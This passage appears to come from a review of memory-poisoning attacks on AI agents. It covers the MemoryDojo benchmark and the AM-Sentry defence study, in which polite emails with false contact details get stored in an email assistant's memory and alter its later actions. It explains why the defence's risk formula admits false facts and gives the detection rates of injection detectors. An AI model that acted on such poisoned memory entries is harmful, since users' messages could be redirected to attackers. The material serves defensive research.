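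The article gives no detection or false positive rates and no figure for how many steps of warning a monitor would have. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* ("AI agents have learned to hide an attack in their own memory", 2026) notes that the attacks were simulated and so cannot indicate how common such attacks are. The study is a good reason to test agents over whole sequences of sessions, but it does not yet show that a monitor can catch the attacks in time.

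*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that takes an agent through a series of sessions and updates the agent's memory after each one. It plants poison in a tool's output so that researchers can follow the effects into later sessions.

### AM-Sentry and the cost in usefulness

Alarms may come too late, so developers still have reason to keep poison away from the agent, provided the agent stays useful. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, measured both sides of this trade-off for an office assistant that handles email and calendars. In a typical attack, a polite email falsely says that a colleague's address has changed. The researchers tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four language models. Undefended agents stored the poison in about 98% of cases, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60%.

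The AM-Sentry defence combines a policy for saving memory entries with a screen that checks entries when the agent retrieves them. The screen drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and contain orders or unverifiable claims.

The researchers wrote three saving policies. The loosest asks a language model whether the entry will be useful. In the middle one, the model scores the entry from 0 to 1 on four scales, and a program calculates

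usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An order scores 1.0 for type and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin, so an order in such an email has a risk of 0.8 and the program rejects it. Contact details score only 0.1 for type, which keeps their risk at 0.1 or less whoever sent them. The formula is therefore strict about orders but lenient about false facts, and the polite emails contained mostly false facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program still saved 70% to 84% of the poison.

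Under the strictest policy, a model scores each entry on whether it could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages, and rejects any that score badly. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This cut the storage rate to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, still admitted 77%. With the retrieval screen added, attacks changed the agent's behaviour in under 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama.

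Ordinary prompt-injection detectors did badly on the same emails. PromptArmor caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of the polite ones, and DataFilter caught none of either kind.

To measure usefulness, Torres and colleagues gave each agent a simulated five-day working week in which some facts changed, such as the date of a deadline, then tested what it remembered and whether it used its tools correctly. The main results are for a memory system called A-Mem. The agent's answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones. This score fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the strictest policy or with the screen, and hardly changed with DeepSeek. With Llama, the agent became less useful even under the loosest policy because Llama rejected legitimate entries indiscriminately, so using a weak model as judge makes the agent both less safe and less useful.

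Unlike origin-bound authority, AM-Sentry can keep a false entry out of an answer as well as out of an action. However, it stops fewer attacks, and nobody has tested it against an adaptive attacker. The researchers chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. They simulated only five days, which is too short to show whether the policy discards notes that a user would want months later.
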